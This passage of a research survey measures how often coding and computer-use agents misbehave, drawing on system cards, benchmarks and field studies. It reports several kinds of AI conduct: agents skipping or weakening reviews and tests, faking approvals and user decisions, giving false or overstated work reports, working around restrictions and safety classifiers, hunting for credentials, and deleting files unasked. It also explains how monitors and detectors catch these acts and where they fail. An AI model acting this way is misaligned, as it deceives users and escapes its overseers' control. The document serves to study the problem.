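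Anthropic runs a similar monitor on its internal traffic and reports the results per completion, meaning per model response. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The agent tended to make these attempts when it lacked access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. For example, it sometimes searched for other credentials when it didn't have the right login.

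Unauthorized data transfers, such as putting confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open, occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. Anthropic also counted "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, but did not report the total amount of use, so the rate is unknown.

Anthropic gives the same limit of 0.01% for Claude Opus 5. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also gives a limit of 0.01% for working around safety classifiers or broken security checks. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user when a deletion required the user's explicit approval. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, the model planned to launch another agent with permission checks turned off.

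These are upper limits, so they can't show whether agents improved between April and September. All three cards would look the same whether the true rate had fallen from 0.009% to 0.001% or risen from 0.001% to 0.009%. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 "probably" gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5.

The monitored traffic includes evaluations as well as ordinary work. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour would raise the rate, and thousands of routine test questions would lower it. The figures also include attempts that did no damage, because auto mode blocked several of the actions Anthropic describes.

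### Why benchmark rates are much higher

Benchmarks often give rates hundreds of times higher than monitoring does. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks from a set of about 7,400, based on 115 real code repositories. After each run, software compared the repository's files with the originals. This catches deletions even when nobody complains, which the Notre Dame study could not do.

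Two open-source agents running three models deleted at least one file without being asked in 8% to 24% of runs on tasks that involved deleting or moving files. On tasks that involved writing a function, no combination of agent and model did so in more than 0.5% of runs.

The benchmark's overall rate depends on how many tasks of each type the researchers included. With GPT-5, the agent smolagents made unrequested deletions in 24% of the file tasks and none of the function tasks. If file tasks were 1% of a developer's work, the overall rate would be 0.24%, and if they were 20%, it would be 4.8%. Real file tasks may also be easier than the benchmark's. In one part of the benchmark, the researchers hide a file from another project in a folder and ask the agent to find and remove it.

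The threshold for counting a violation is also low. A developer can usually restore a deleted source file from version control in seconds. One of the study's main results, a 50.5% rate of "unintended modification of user inputs", comes from tasks in which the agent had to write a function from a description in the file. The test checks only whether that description changed, so rewording it counts as a violation.

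A model's rate of destructive actions can vary widely between tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, where the model continued a partly written session, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time.

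Measured rates of credential misuse vary even more. In the tests for its September system card, Anthropic gave models computer tasks behind a login screen without giving them a password. Every production model tried to obtain or guess credentials in 100% of these tasks. Some of the training tasks had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. A classifier for clear-cut credential misuse flagged Mythos 5.1 in only 0.43% of episodes across all of its training tasks, and in none on an older, fixed set of training tasks. The 100% figure is useful for fixing the behaviour, but to estimate how often it would happen in real use, a user would also need to know how often an agent meets a login screen without a password.

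### The figures side by side

| Source | What it counts | Population | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Any damage to code or systems | 20,574 public sessions | Developer's objection, then a judge | 667 per 10,000 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Hard-to-reverse damage | The same | The same | 5 per 10,000 sessions (3 to 10) |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe weakening of monitoring or review | SWE-chat sessions | Judge | 190 per 10,000 sessions |
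| Anthropic, manual approval | Unrequested harm of 7 or higher | Flagged sessions from opted-in accounts | Safety pipeline, then a model | 6.3% of flagged sessions |
| Anthropic, auto mode | The same | The same | The same | 2.4% of flagged sessions |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Moderate alerts, including deliberate tests | Employees' coding agents | Monitor that reads whole traces | About 0.1 to 1 per 10,000 traces |
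| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Getting around restrictions | Internal use | Monitor | Under 1 per 10,000 completions |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Unauthorized data transfer | Internal use | Monitor | Under 0.02 per 10,000 completions |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Getting around restrictions | Internal use | Monitor | Under 1 per 10,000 completions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Getting around restrictions | Internal use and evaluations | Monitor | Under 1 per 10,000 completions |
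| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Planning to launch agents without permission checks | The same | Monitor | Under 0.1 per 10,000 completions |
| Do and colleagues | Unrequested file deletion | Benchmark tasks on deleting or moving files | Comparison of files | 800 to 2,400 per 10,000 runs |

Much of the gap between the system cards and the Notre Dame study comes from measuring per completion rather than per session. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. If each action takes one completion, a limit of 1 per 10,000 completions allows up to 40 affected sessions in every 10,000. In sessions of 200 completions, it allows up to 200. The true number could be far lower, but the limit alone doesn't show that Anthropic's internal agents cause less trouble than the ones Tang and colleagues studied.

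The severity threshold affects the measured rate just as much. In the Notre Dame data, counting only hard-to-reverse damage instead of any damage lowers the rate by a factor of 125. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts used an even higher threshold, counting only break-ins to outside systems. It found four incidents, or about 0.00008 per 10,000 transcripts.

The company monitors may also miss accidental destructive actions. Most of the behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic describe involves an agent getting around a restriction. A monitor built to find such evasion might not flag an agent that runs an ordinary test command and wipes a live database by mistake. Acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of real harm in the ROGUE-AI collection. If the monitors miss many of these errors, the companies' rates understate how often agents take destructive actions, even if they are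 accurate for evasion.

Finally, employees of an AI company are unusual users. They know the agents' weaknesses, and at Anthropic they work in auto mode by default. But they also try new models before anyone else and give them difficult work on valuable systems. Agents could make errors more or less often for them than for a small business with one database and no backup, and none of these measurements includes enough such businesses to tell.

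## Measured rates of false reports and skipped checks

Researchers measure how often agents give false reports by comparing what an agent wrote with the actions in its trace.

### Checking claims against actions

The comparison has three steps:

1. List the factual claims in the agent's messages about what it did, what works and what it checked. Leave out plans and predictions.
2. For each claim, find the tool call that would support it and read the result.
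3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a login bug and put the new version online. The agent edits one file, tries to deploy the new version and gets an error. Its final message makes three claims:

| Claim | What the trace contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed the expiry check" | An edit to that check | Supported |
| "All tests pass" | No command that runs tests | Without evidence |
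| "The new version is live" | A deployment command that ended in an error | Contradicted |

The tests might pass, so a reviewer can't call the second claim false. But the agent had no basis for it, and a user who believed it might merge untested code. Before labeling the claim "without evidence", the reviewer should rule out a test run missing from the log, such as one by a subagent. A run before the agent's last edit wouldn't support the claim, because it tested older code.

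*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses fixed text rules to find test commands and claims of success. The rule for success claims agreed with a language model's labels on 18 of the 20 requests that the researchers had not used to write the rules. The agents ran some kind of test in 99.7% of requests and the project's own test suite in 85.0%. In another controlled experiment, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. Agents therefore seem to rarely claim success on benchmark tasks without running a test, and most false reports probably take other forms.

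A true report that tests passed can also mislead. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the feature was right. An agent that reported the feature complete whenever its own tests passed would have been wrong almost half the time.

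### Mistakes, omissions and fabrications

A trace rarely shows whether an agent meant to mislead, so reviewers can instead classify false reports by the evidence the agent had. The research lab Transluce gives examples in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

- **Mistake.** The agent had real evidence but concluded too much from it. One agent added a link to a website's menu, deployed the site and listed the link under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page.
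- **Omission.** The trace contains a failure or a drastic action that the report leaves out, such as a timeout in a test that the agent then describes as successful.
- **Fabrication.** Nothing in the trace could be the source of the claim. One agent's tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a specific choice by the user each time and saved the choices in a file that later agents would treat as settled.

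Omissions are the hardest to find, because a judge has to read the whole trace to notice what is missing from the report. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) makes omissions easier to find by using small test projects in which the researchers know what the agent should disclose. In some tests, the user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did this.

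In these tests, agents seldom took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 set-ups never did so in 12 runs, but a set-up with that record could still have a true rate as high as 22%.

### The Transluce study

Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions for two behaviours. "Overselling" means leaving the user with a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a test, review or other check without the user's permission. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, the public logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

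For each behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Fable turned a short description and some annotated examples into detailed rules, which the researchers rewrote by hand where needed. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read the cases rated severe, compared the results with a small set of human labels and revised the rules again. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. Whenever it rated a case severe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the rating.

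A case was rated severe if it had serious consequences (SEV 2 or above), such as untested code going live, or if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result. The severe rate is a poor measure of harm because flagrant cases count even without serious consequences. For example, Transluce rated the invented user decisions as severe, although the user objected and the agent's file did little damage. However, the judge had to treat unclear cases as not severe, which would lower the rate.

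| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe weakening of checks | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Any weakening of checks | 14.7% | 0.7% |

The "any" figures are less reliable than the "severe" ones because the second model reviewed only severe cases. Transluce also doesn't say how often the judge matched the human labels, so readers can't correct any of the rates for the judge's mistakes.

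### Why the two groups differ so much

Severe overselling was about 18 times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rounded percentages imply only two to five severe cases in Transluce's sessions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The tasks may have been different. Transluce took the idea for its categories from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, expects such behaviour to be more common in very difficult tasks, hard-to-check work and long autonomous runs. If Transluce's staff gave agents shorter jobs and watched them more closely, they would have seen less of it. This can't be tested because no breakdown of the tasks has been published.

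The two sets of sessions may also have involved different models. Claude Opus 4.6 handled 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis, but the published results by model don't cover Transluce's own sessions. Within SWE-chat, the share of sessions with any overselling ranged from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (37 sessions) to 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 (46 sessions). Both samples are small, and Transluce warns against comparing models that worked on different tasks. Anthropic reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. The SWE-chat rates may therefore be too high for current models.

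The rate of weakened checks also depends on how many sessions require a review, and many don't. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit code review rules, accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Excluding that user would lower the rate from 1.9% to a little over 1%, depending on how many sessions the user had. Because the cases cluster so heavily, the 1.9% figure is also much less certain than a sample of 4,990 sessions would suggest. A better denominator would be the number of sessions in which some review rule applied, but Transluce doesn't report it.

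### What the skipped checks led to

In the severe cases, agents merged code without the project's required review, turned off tests, or recorded approvals that no reviewer had given. One agent merged its own work without the required human approval, and the project's software then deployed it automatically. In their written reasoning, agents often called the skipped step disproportionate or the change minor.

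Some of these agents told the user what they had done. Transluce counts a skipped check even if the agent discloses it, so the 1.9% should not be added to the 1.8% for a total of false reports. The judge didn't count "just get it done" as permission to skip a check. This is a sensible rule for finding unauthorized actions, but some users may not have minded the skipped checks. For example, one user kept asking an agent for more changes after it had repeatedly merged code despite the project's restrictions.

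The researchers often couldn't tell from the transcripts how much a skipped check mattered. Agents frequently wrote that a failing test had nothing to do with their change, but they seldom confirmed it, and the researchers didn't have the full code to check for themselves. In some sessions the only evidence was the user's reaction, and some users later withdrew their complaints. Other sessions ended before anyone could find out whether the code worked.

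### False reports that developers noticed

Tang and colleagues labelled 22.58% of their 16,118 episodes as inaccurate self-reporting. The agent typically claimed that a feature, upload or test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In 27.56% of these episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting a condition as met when a required file was missing.

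The 22.58% is a share of episodes in which a developer objected to something, so it excludes sessions without objections, and a session with five objections counts five times. It corresponds to about 3,640 false reports in 20,574 sessions, or 17.7 per 100 sessions. Since one session can contain several false reports, at most 17.7% of sessions had one that the developer challenged.

The same distinction matters when comparing products. False reports make up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). But episodes of all kinds are less frequent on the command line, so false reports occur only about 1.4 times per 100 turns there, compared with 2.7 in editors.

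False reports also grew as a share of all episodes over time, but the growth within either editor or command-line sessions alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The shift towards command-line agents may account for part of the overall growth, because false reports make up a larger share of command-line episodes than of editor episodes.

### The study of unfaithful work reports

Developers can object only to false reports they notice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the others by checking a random sample of reports against the traces. They call a claim unfaithful if the traces contradict it or if it goes beyond what the traces establish.

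To learn what such claims look like, the researchers first took 1,221 of the SWE-chat cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This left 395 claims, and they could classify 339 of them.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after sending the code to the wrong place |
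| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One component blamed for a fault without a test to isolate it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new version called "healthy" after a health check of the old one |

(The percentages add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

Many of these reports described real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the pull request it was supposed to update. A judge that checked only for a successful test run would have accepted the report. The frequencies may differ among claims that nobody challenged, since users can easily see that a feature is broken but may never test an explanation of why.

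For the random sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports about work. One researcher checked every claim against the trace up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 33% to 42%, accounting only for sampling error. Yang and colleagues say the figure is not a rate for all reports in SWE-chat, partly because they sampled only one report per session, so a report from a session with 20 was less likely to be included than one that was the only report in its session. They also left some claims unresolved, and the true share is higher if any of those were unfaithful.

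Some of the unfaithful claims were minor, such as a report of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. The 37% is close to Transluce's 34.7% for any overselling, though the studies count different units and use different rules. Only about one in 19 of Transluce's overselling sessions was severe. Reports with some unsupported claim therefore seem to be common, and seriously false ones seem to be much rarer.

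### How well a detector finds unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the trace. Its instructions are based on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same traces and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
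| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The test covered 2,356 claims. Based on the published figures, about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed around 60 of those and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims. A detector that finds 87% of unfaithful claims is good enough for estimating how common they are, provided that people check samples of its output. The researchers acknowledge that their labels could share some of the detector's errors, so its true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

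Severe false reports are much harder to count this way. If only one claim in 100 were a severe false report, just 28% of the flags from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

### Descriptions of pull requests

A pull request's description is also a report, and reviewers may rely on it to decide what to read. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Software compared each description with the size of the change, the types of file changed and the type of task, and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). People read 432 descriptions with a partial or serious mismatch, and the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a claim about changes that the agent had not made.

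The 1.7% could easily be too low. In a test on 600 human-labelled pull requests, the software found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. It also can't detect whether code does what its description says, so it would miss most of the overstated success in Yang and colleagues' study.

GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of mismatches, 8.7%, compared with 0.4% for Devin. Some of the flagged descriptions may belong to unfinished drafts rather than being false reports, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests. False descriptions were most likely to do harm in the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged across all five agents, about 0.6% of all merged pull requests.

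### How false reports hide other errors

A user who believes a job went well has little reason to look for damage. False reports of success therefore lower every measured error rate that depends on users noticing errors, including rates based on objections, complaints and reverts.

Suppose agents delete important files in 100 sessions, and users discover the loss 90% of the time if the agent reports it and 30% of the time if the agent reports success. If the agents report the loss in 80 sessions, users discover 78 of the deletions. If a new model deletes files just as often but reports the loss in only 40 sessions, users discover 54. The error rate measured from users' discoveries falls by 31%, although the agents do as much damage as before.

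User complaints can give a distorted comparison of models. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, final messages from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm more often than those from GPT-5.6-luna. If both models did equal damage in real use, users would probably complain less about Gemini.

A false claim can cause damage after the session ends. Yang and colleagues point out that once someone has accepted the claim, it may never be checked again, because the next developer or agent reads the report instead of retracing the work. When the damage appears, people may not connect it with the session that caused it. Language models used as judges may also miss damage because they can give too much weight to a confident closing message.

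Skipped checks hide errors, as false reports do. A test an agent has turned off can't fail, so a company that counts failed tests would see fewer failures. Checking the actual files and databases avoids both problems, as long as the sample includes sessions where the agent reported success and the user seemed satisfied.

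## Security damage from coding agents in real use

A coding agent can damage security by writing insecure code that someone later ships, or by doing something insecure while it works, such as exposing a password, opening a private system to outsiders or installing a package from an untrusted source. An insecure action takes effect at once, even if nobody notices, while insecure code does no harm until it runs somewhere an attacker can reach. Months may pass before anyone finds the flaw in the code.

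*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) gives an example from data-formulator, an open-source Microsoft project. GitHub Copilot added a function that put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query. An attacker who controlled that name could have run commands on the database. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

### Tracing a published vulnerability to an agent

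By the time someone publishes a flaw, the session's logs may be gone, so researchers look for the agent's traces in the code's history. The main public count is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. Vibe Security Radar starts from published security advisories and works backwards:

1. Find the commit (a saved change to the code) that fixed the flaw.
2. Use Git's record of who last changed each line to find the commit that introduced the flawed code.
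3. Check that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag that names Claude or the email address of an agent's account.
4. Have a language model read the fix and the suspect commit and decide whether the commit really caused the flaw.

By 24 March 2026, the radar had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them of critical or high severity. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* puts the total for 2025 at about 18. The monthly counts for 2026 were 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

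Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the team scanned had a fix that the radar could trace. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those, compared with 0.17% of all the advisories, and even 0.7% is probably too low an estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools cause. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, describes the count as a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. AI tools appear to have written much of it, but most of their traces are gone, and the team can confirm only about 20 cases. Those 20 would be over a quarter of the 74 vulnerabilities confirmed at the time, so the count also depends heavily on one project.

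The rise from 6 to 35 vulnerabilities a month may only reflect greater use of agents. Claude Code co-authored 22 public commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Dividing March's vulnerabilities by March's commits wouldn't show how often commits introduce vulnerabilities, because much of the flawed code dates from earlier months.

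### What signatures miss

Whether code is credited to an agent depends on settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its tag with any text and Cursor lets them turn its tag off. Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. Such a change could raise or lower the number of flaws traced to Copilot even if the code it writes stays the same.

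The number of commits found also depends on which signature researchers look for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. In a snapshot from December 2024, they found Cursor's settings file in 28,909 projects but no commits that carried Cursor's name. For the same reason, the radar can't fairly rank tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of its cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

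Zhao's team is building models to recognize AI-written code without signatures, but this is difficult. Horikawa and colleagues tested such detectors on 7.8 million commits with the signatures hidden. Agents have recognizable habits. For example, the typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, and at most a third of a detector's flags were correct. That may be enough to choose which commits to review, but not to blame an agent for a particular flaw.

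Missing signatures also distort comparisons with people, because unsigned agent commits are counted as human. Suppose agents leak a password in 3% of commits and people in 1.5%. If a fifth of the commits counted as human actually came from agents, the human rate would appear to be 1.8%, and agents would look about 1.7 times as likely to leak a password instead of twice as likely.

### Leaked credentials in commits

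GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for passwords, access keys and other secrets. It reports that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian sells secret-scanning tools, so it benefits if companies worry about leaks.

The 3.2% doesn't fit GitGuardian's monthly figures. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) in August and fell to 13 by December, and a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. December accounted for more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had matched the peak, the average would have been only about 2.6%. GitGuardian may have used different counting rules for the two figures. The monthly data still support a weaker claim, that Claude Code's commits leaked secrets at up to 2.4 times the human rate in the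 middle of 2025 and at about the human rate by the end of the year.

Commit size could explain much of the gap at the peak. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as people's. If that was also true in August, Claude Code leaked only about 1.2 times as many secrets per line as people did.

The later decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and GitGuardian suggests the model or the tools around it had improved. But the number of Claude Code commits was also growing very fast, so the later commits may have come from different kinds of users and projects.

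A co-author tag also doesn't show who put the secret in the code. The developer may have pasted in a key or told the agent to use it, and a person usually decides to publish the commit.

### Comparisons with human programmers

A study of pull requests found the opposite. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used software to scan the code that human developers and five agents added in pull requests to popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The scan found at least one insecure pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. It found passwords or keys in 0.9% of the agents' and 2.2% of the humans'.

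The results differ from GitGuardian's partly because the two datasets cover different agents. OpenAI's Codex made more than half of the agents' pull requests, and only 0.5% of its requests contained a credential. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, higher than the human rate, as in GitGuardian's data. But that is only 8 of 241 pull requests, and the 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.5% includes the human rate. Khosravani and Mockus also found that pull requests and commits capture different agents. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, while Claude Code is the largest by commits in their latest data and almost absent from pull requests.

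Claude Code's pull requests were about twice as likely as people's to contain an insecure pattern. They were also longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52, and a longer change has more places for an insecure pattern. Per line, the differences between people and each of the five agents were negligible.

Agents did much worse in SWE-chat, where Baumann and colleagues report that a security scanner found 3.8 times as many new problems per committed line when agents wrote nearly all the code as when people wrote all of it. The type of project could explain some of this. If developers leave whole websites to agents but write small calculations themselves, the agents' code will contain more logins and database queries, where security flaws are common. Review could also matter, since Kraishan's projects all had more than 100 GitHub stars and were more likely to have maintainers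 who check changes.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) looked at bugs of all kinds and found mostly no significant difference between agents' and people's pull requests. None of these comparisons gave agents and people the same tasks, so they can't show which would write safer code for a given job.

Agents can also increase the number of flaws by increasing output, even if their changes are flawed no more often than people's. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer roughly doubled. If a company doubles its output and cuts the share of flawed changes by a quarter, it still produces 50% more flawed changes.

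### From insecure code to actual harm

Liu and colleagues ran scanners on the code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI assistants. The assistants introduced at least one security problem in 5,142 commits, or 1.7%, and added about 1.5 problems for every one they removed. Many of these problems were patterns that are dangerous only in some circumstances. For example, a program that builds a file path from a variable is safe if no outsider can control the variable.

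An insecure pattern does harm only if it passes several further steps:

Exploited flaws = changes × share insecure × share merged × share deployed × share usable by an attacker × share exploited.

Each share applies only to the flaws that passed the step before.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides some evidence on the later steps. The researchers collected 8,695 web applications written almost entirely by agents and found that 984 (11.3%) were publicly deployed. They had agents audit 200 of those for possible vulnerabilities, which produced 2,125 candidates after duplicates were removed. A validation agent tried to trigger each one with a harmless probe, and two people reviewed those that passed. This process confirmed 1,186 candidates (56%), and 91% of the audited applications had at least one confirmed vulnerability. The researchers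 did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the 91% doesn't show that agents did worse than people would have.

The shares in this table are illustrative, with the closest measurements for comparison.

| Step | Assumed share | Left from 1 million changes | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insecure pattern | 2% | 20,000 | Liu and colleagues: 1.7% of commits |
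| Merged | 70% | 14,000 | *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*: 71.5% of agents' pull requests |
| Deployed publicly | 10% | 1,400 | Deng and colleagues: 11.3% of web applications |
| Usable by an attacker | 10% | 140 | Deng and colleagues: 56% of candidate flaws |
| Exploited | 1% | 1.4 | None |

With these numbers, 2% of changes are insecure, but attackers exploit a flaw from only about one change in 700,000. The result depends heavily on the last two steps. If attackers could use 56% of the deployed flaws and exploited 10% of those, there would be 78 exploited flaws per million changes instead of 1.4. The table's lower share of usable flaws allows for scanner findings that no attacker could use, whereas the auditors in the study by Deng and colleagues were looking for exploitable flaws. One exploited flaw can also harm many people, especially in a library that thousands of other programs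 use.

Review and testing may remove fewer flaws than hoped. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. Of these, 98.5% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, and the rest were no more or less likely to be accepted. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found that maintainers merged many flawed changes and often rejected others for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests.

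Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is secure, as Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They gave agents 150 tasks involving insecure code. In one, the program ran a system command built from outside input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input. The researchers confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs, or 17%. They chose tasks about security flaws and ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini, a very old model, so this is not a rate for real use.

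Multiplying averages can also be misleading because the steps are related. People who build an application without reading its code may also be quick to put it online. Suppose that 10% of changes go into such applications, and that 10% of them are insecure and 50% are deployed. Of the other 90%, 1.1% are insecure and 5.6% are deployed. Overall, about 2% of changes are insecure and 10% are deployed, so multiplying the averages gives 0.2% as the share that are both. The correct figure is almost 0.6%, nearly three times as high.

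Leaked credentials can cause damage in fewer steps, because anyone can read a key once it is in a public commit. Someone must still find the key and misuse it while it works, but many keys keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials that were valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Insecure actions and security alerts

*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) reports an early laboratory test in which an agent did 93 software setup tasks with each of five models, all now outdated. The researchers looked for insecure actions, such as putting a password in a command, giving every user full access to a file, or running a downloaded script without checking it. They found such actions in only 1.8% of steps but 21% of runs.

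The runs averaged 27 steps. If the insecure steps had been spread evenly, about 40% of runs would have contained at least one, so errors clustered here too. The detector found only 11 of 18 insecure steps in a hand-labelled sample, though most of the missed steps were ambiguous. The agent worked in an isolated test environment, where giving every user access to a file harms nobody, but the same command on a shared server could expose private data.

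The best evidence from real computers comes from Sophos, which sells software to detect and block attacks. Its *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers seven days in June on customers' Windows machines. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocks caused by coding agents came from rules against stealing credentials and 28.8% from rules against suspicious ways of running programs. Rules that record activity without blocking it mostly matched behaviour resembling attempts to evade detection (38.5%) or contact an attacker's server (34.0%). Agents often trigger these rules just by making network requests and starting other programs.

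The credential rule triggered most often blocks programs that decrypt login data saved in a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for agents, frequently triggered it by decrypting this data to automate a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right, since malware does the same thing.

In another case, Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website using a Windows certificate tool that attackers often use for downloads. After Sophos blocked several attempts, the agent switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. Counting each block as an incident would record one ordinary attempt to install Python as several attacks.

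Other alerts are harder to dismiss. Claude Code, running with its permission checks turned off, closed a user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that run when the computer starts, and Sophos couldn't determine why. The alerts don't show whether either agent was doing what its user asked.

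A dangerous action is a near miss if the software blocks it in time. Damage can also occur without an alert. For example, an agent might install a malicious package with the same command developers use every day, or follow instructions planted in a file and send data through an approved service.

Sophos gives no total for the machines that ran agents, so its percentages describe the mix of alerts and not how common they are.

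## Errors by computer-use agents on other people's websites

Coding agents mostly work on systems that belong to the user or the user's employer, but computer-use agents often act on websites that neither the user nor the agent's maker controls. Errors on those websites are harder to recognize, undo and count.

The effect of a click depends on the site. Pressing "Continue" may open the next page of a form on one site and place an order on another. The agent's trace may contain only the position of the click and a screenshot, so a reviewer has to work out from the page what the click did. Sites also change their pages without notice, so an agent that handled a form correctly one month may get it wrong the next.

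When an agent acts on someone else's website, the result is stored on the site's servers. Users can't restore the earlier state from their own backup and can undo the action only if the site allows it. A shop may cancel an order within the hour, but a user can't take back an email that a stranger has already read. The error may also harm someone other than the user, such as a customer whose details went to the wrong address.

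### One purchase seen from three sides

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one ink cartridge for less than $30. The shop's site is slow, so the agent clicks "Place order" twice.

| Step | Agent's log | User | Shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Buy one black cartridge for under $30" | Writes the request | Nothing |
| Search | Clicks and screenshots | May be watching | Page views, one item in the cart |
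| First click on "Place order" | A click, then a screenshot of the same page | Nothing | Order 1, $28 |
| Second click | The same click, then a thank-you page | Nothing | Order 2, $28 |
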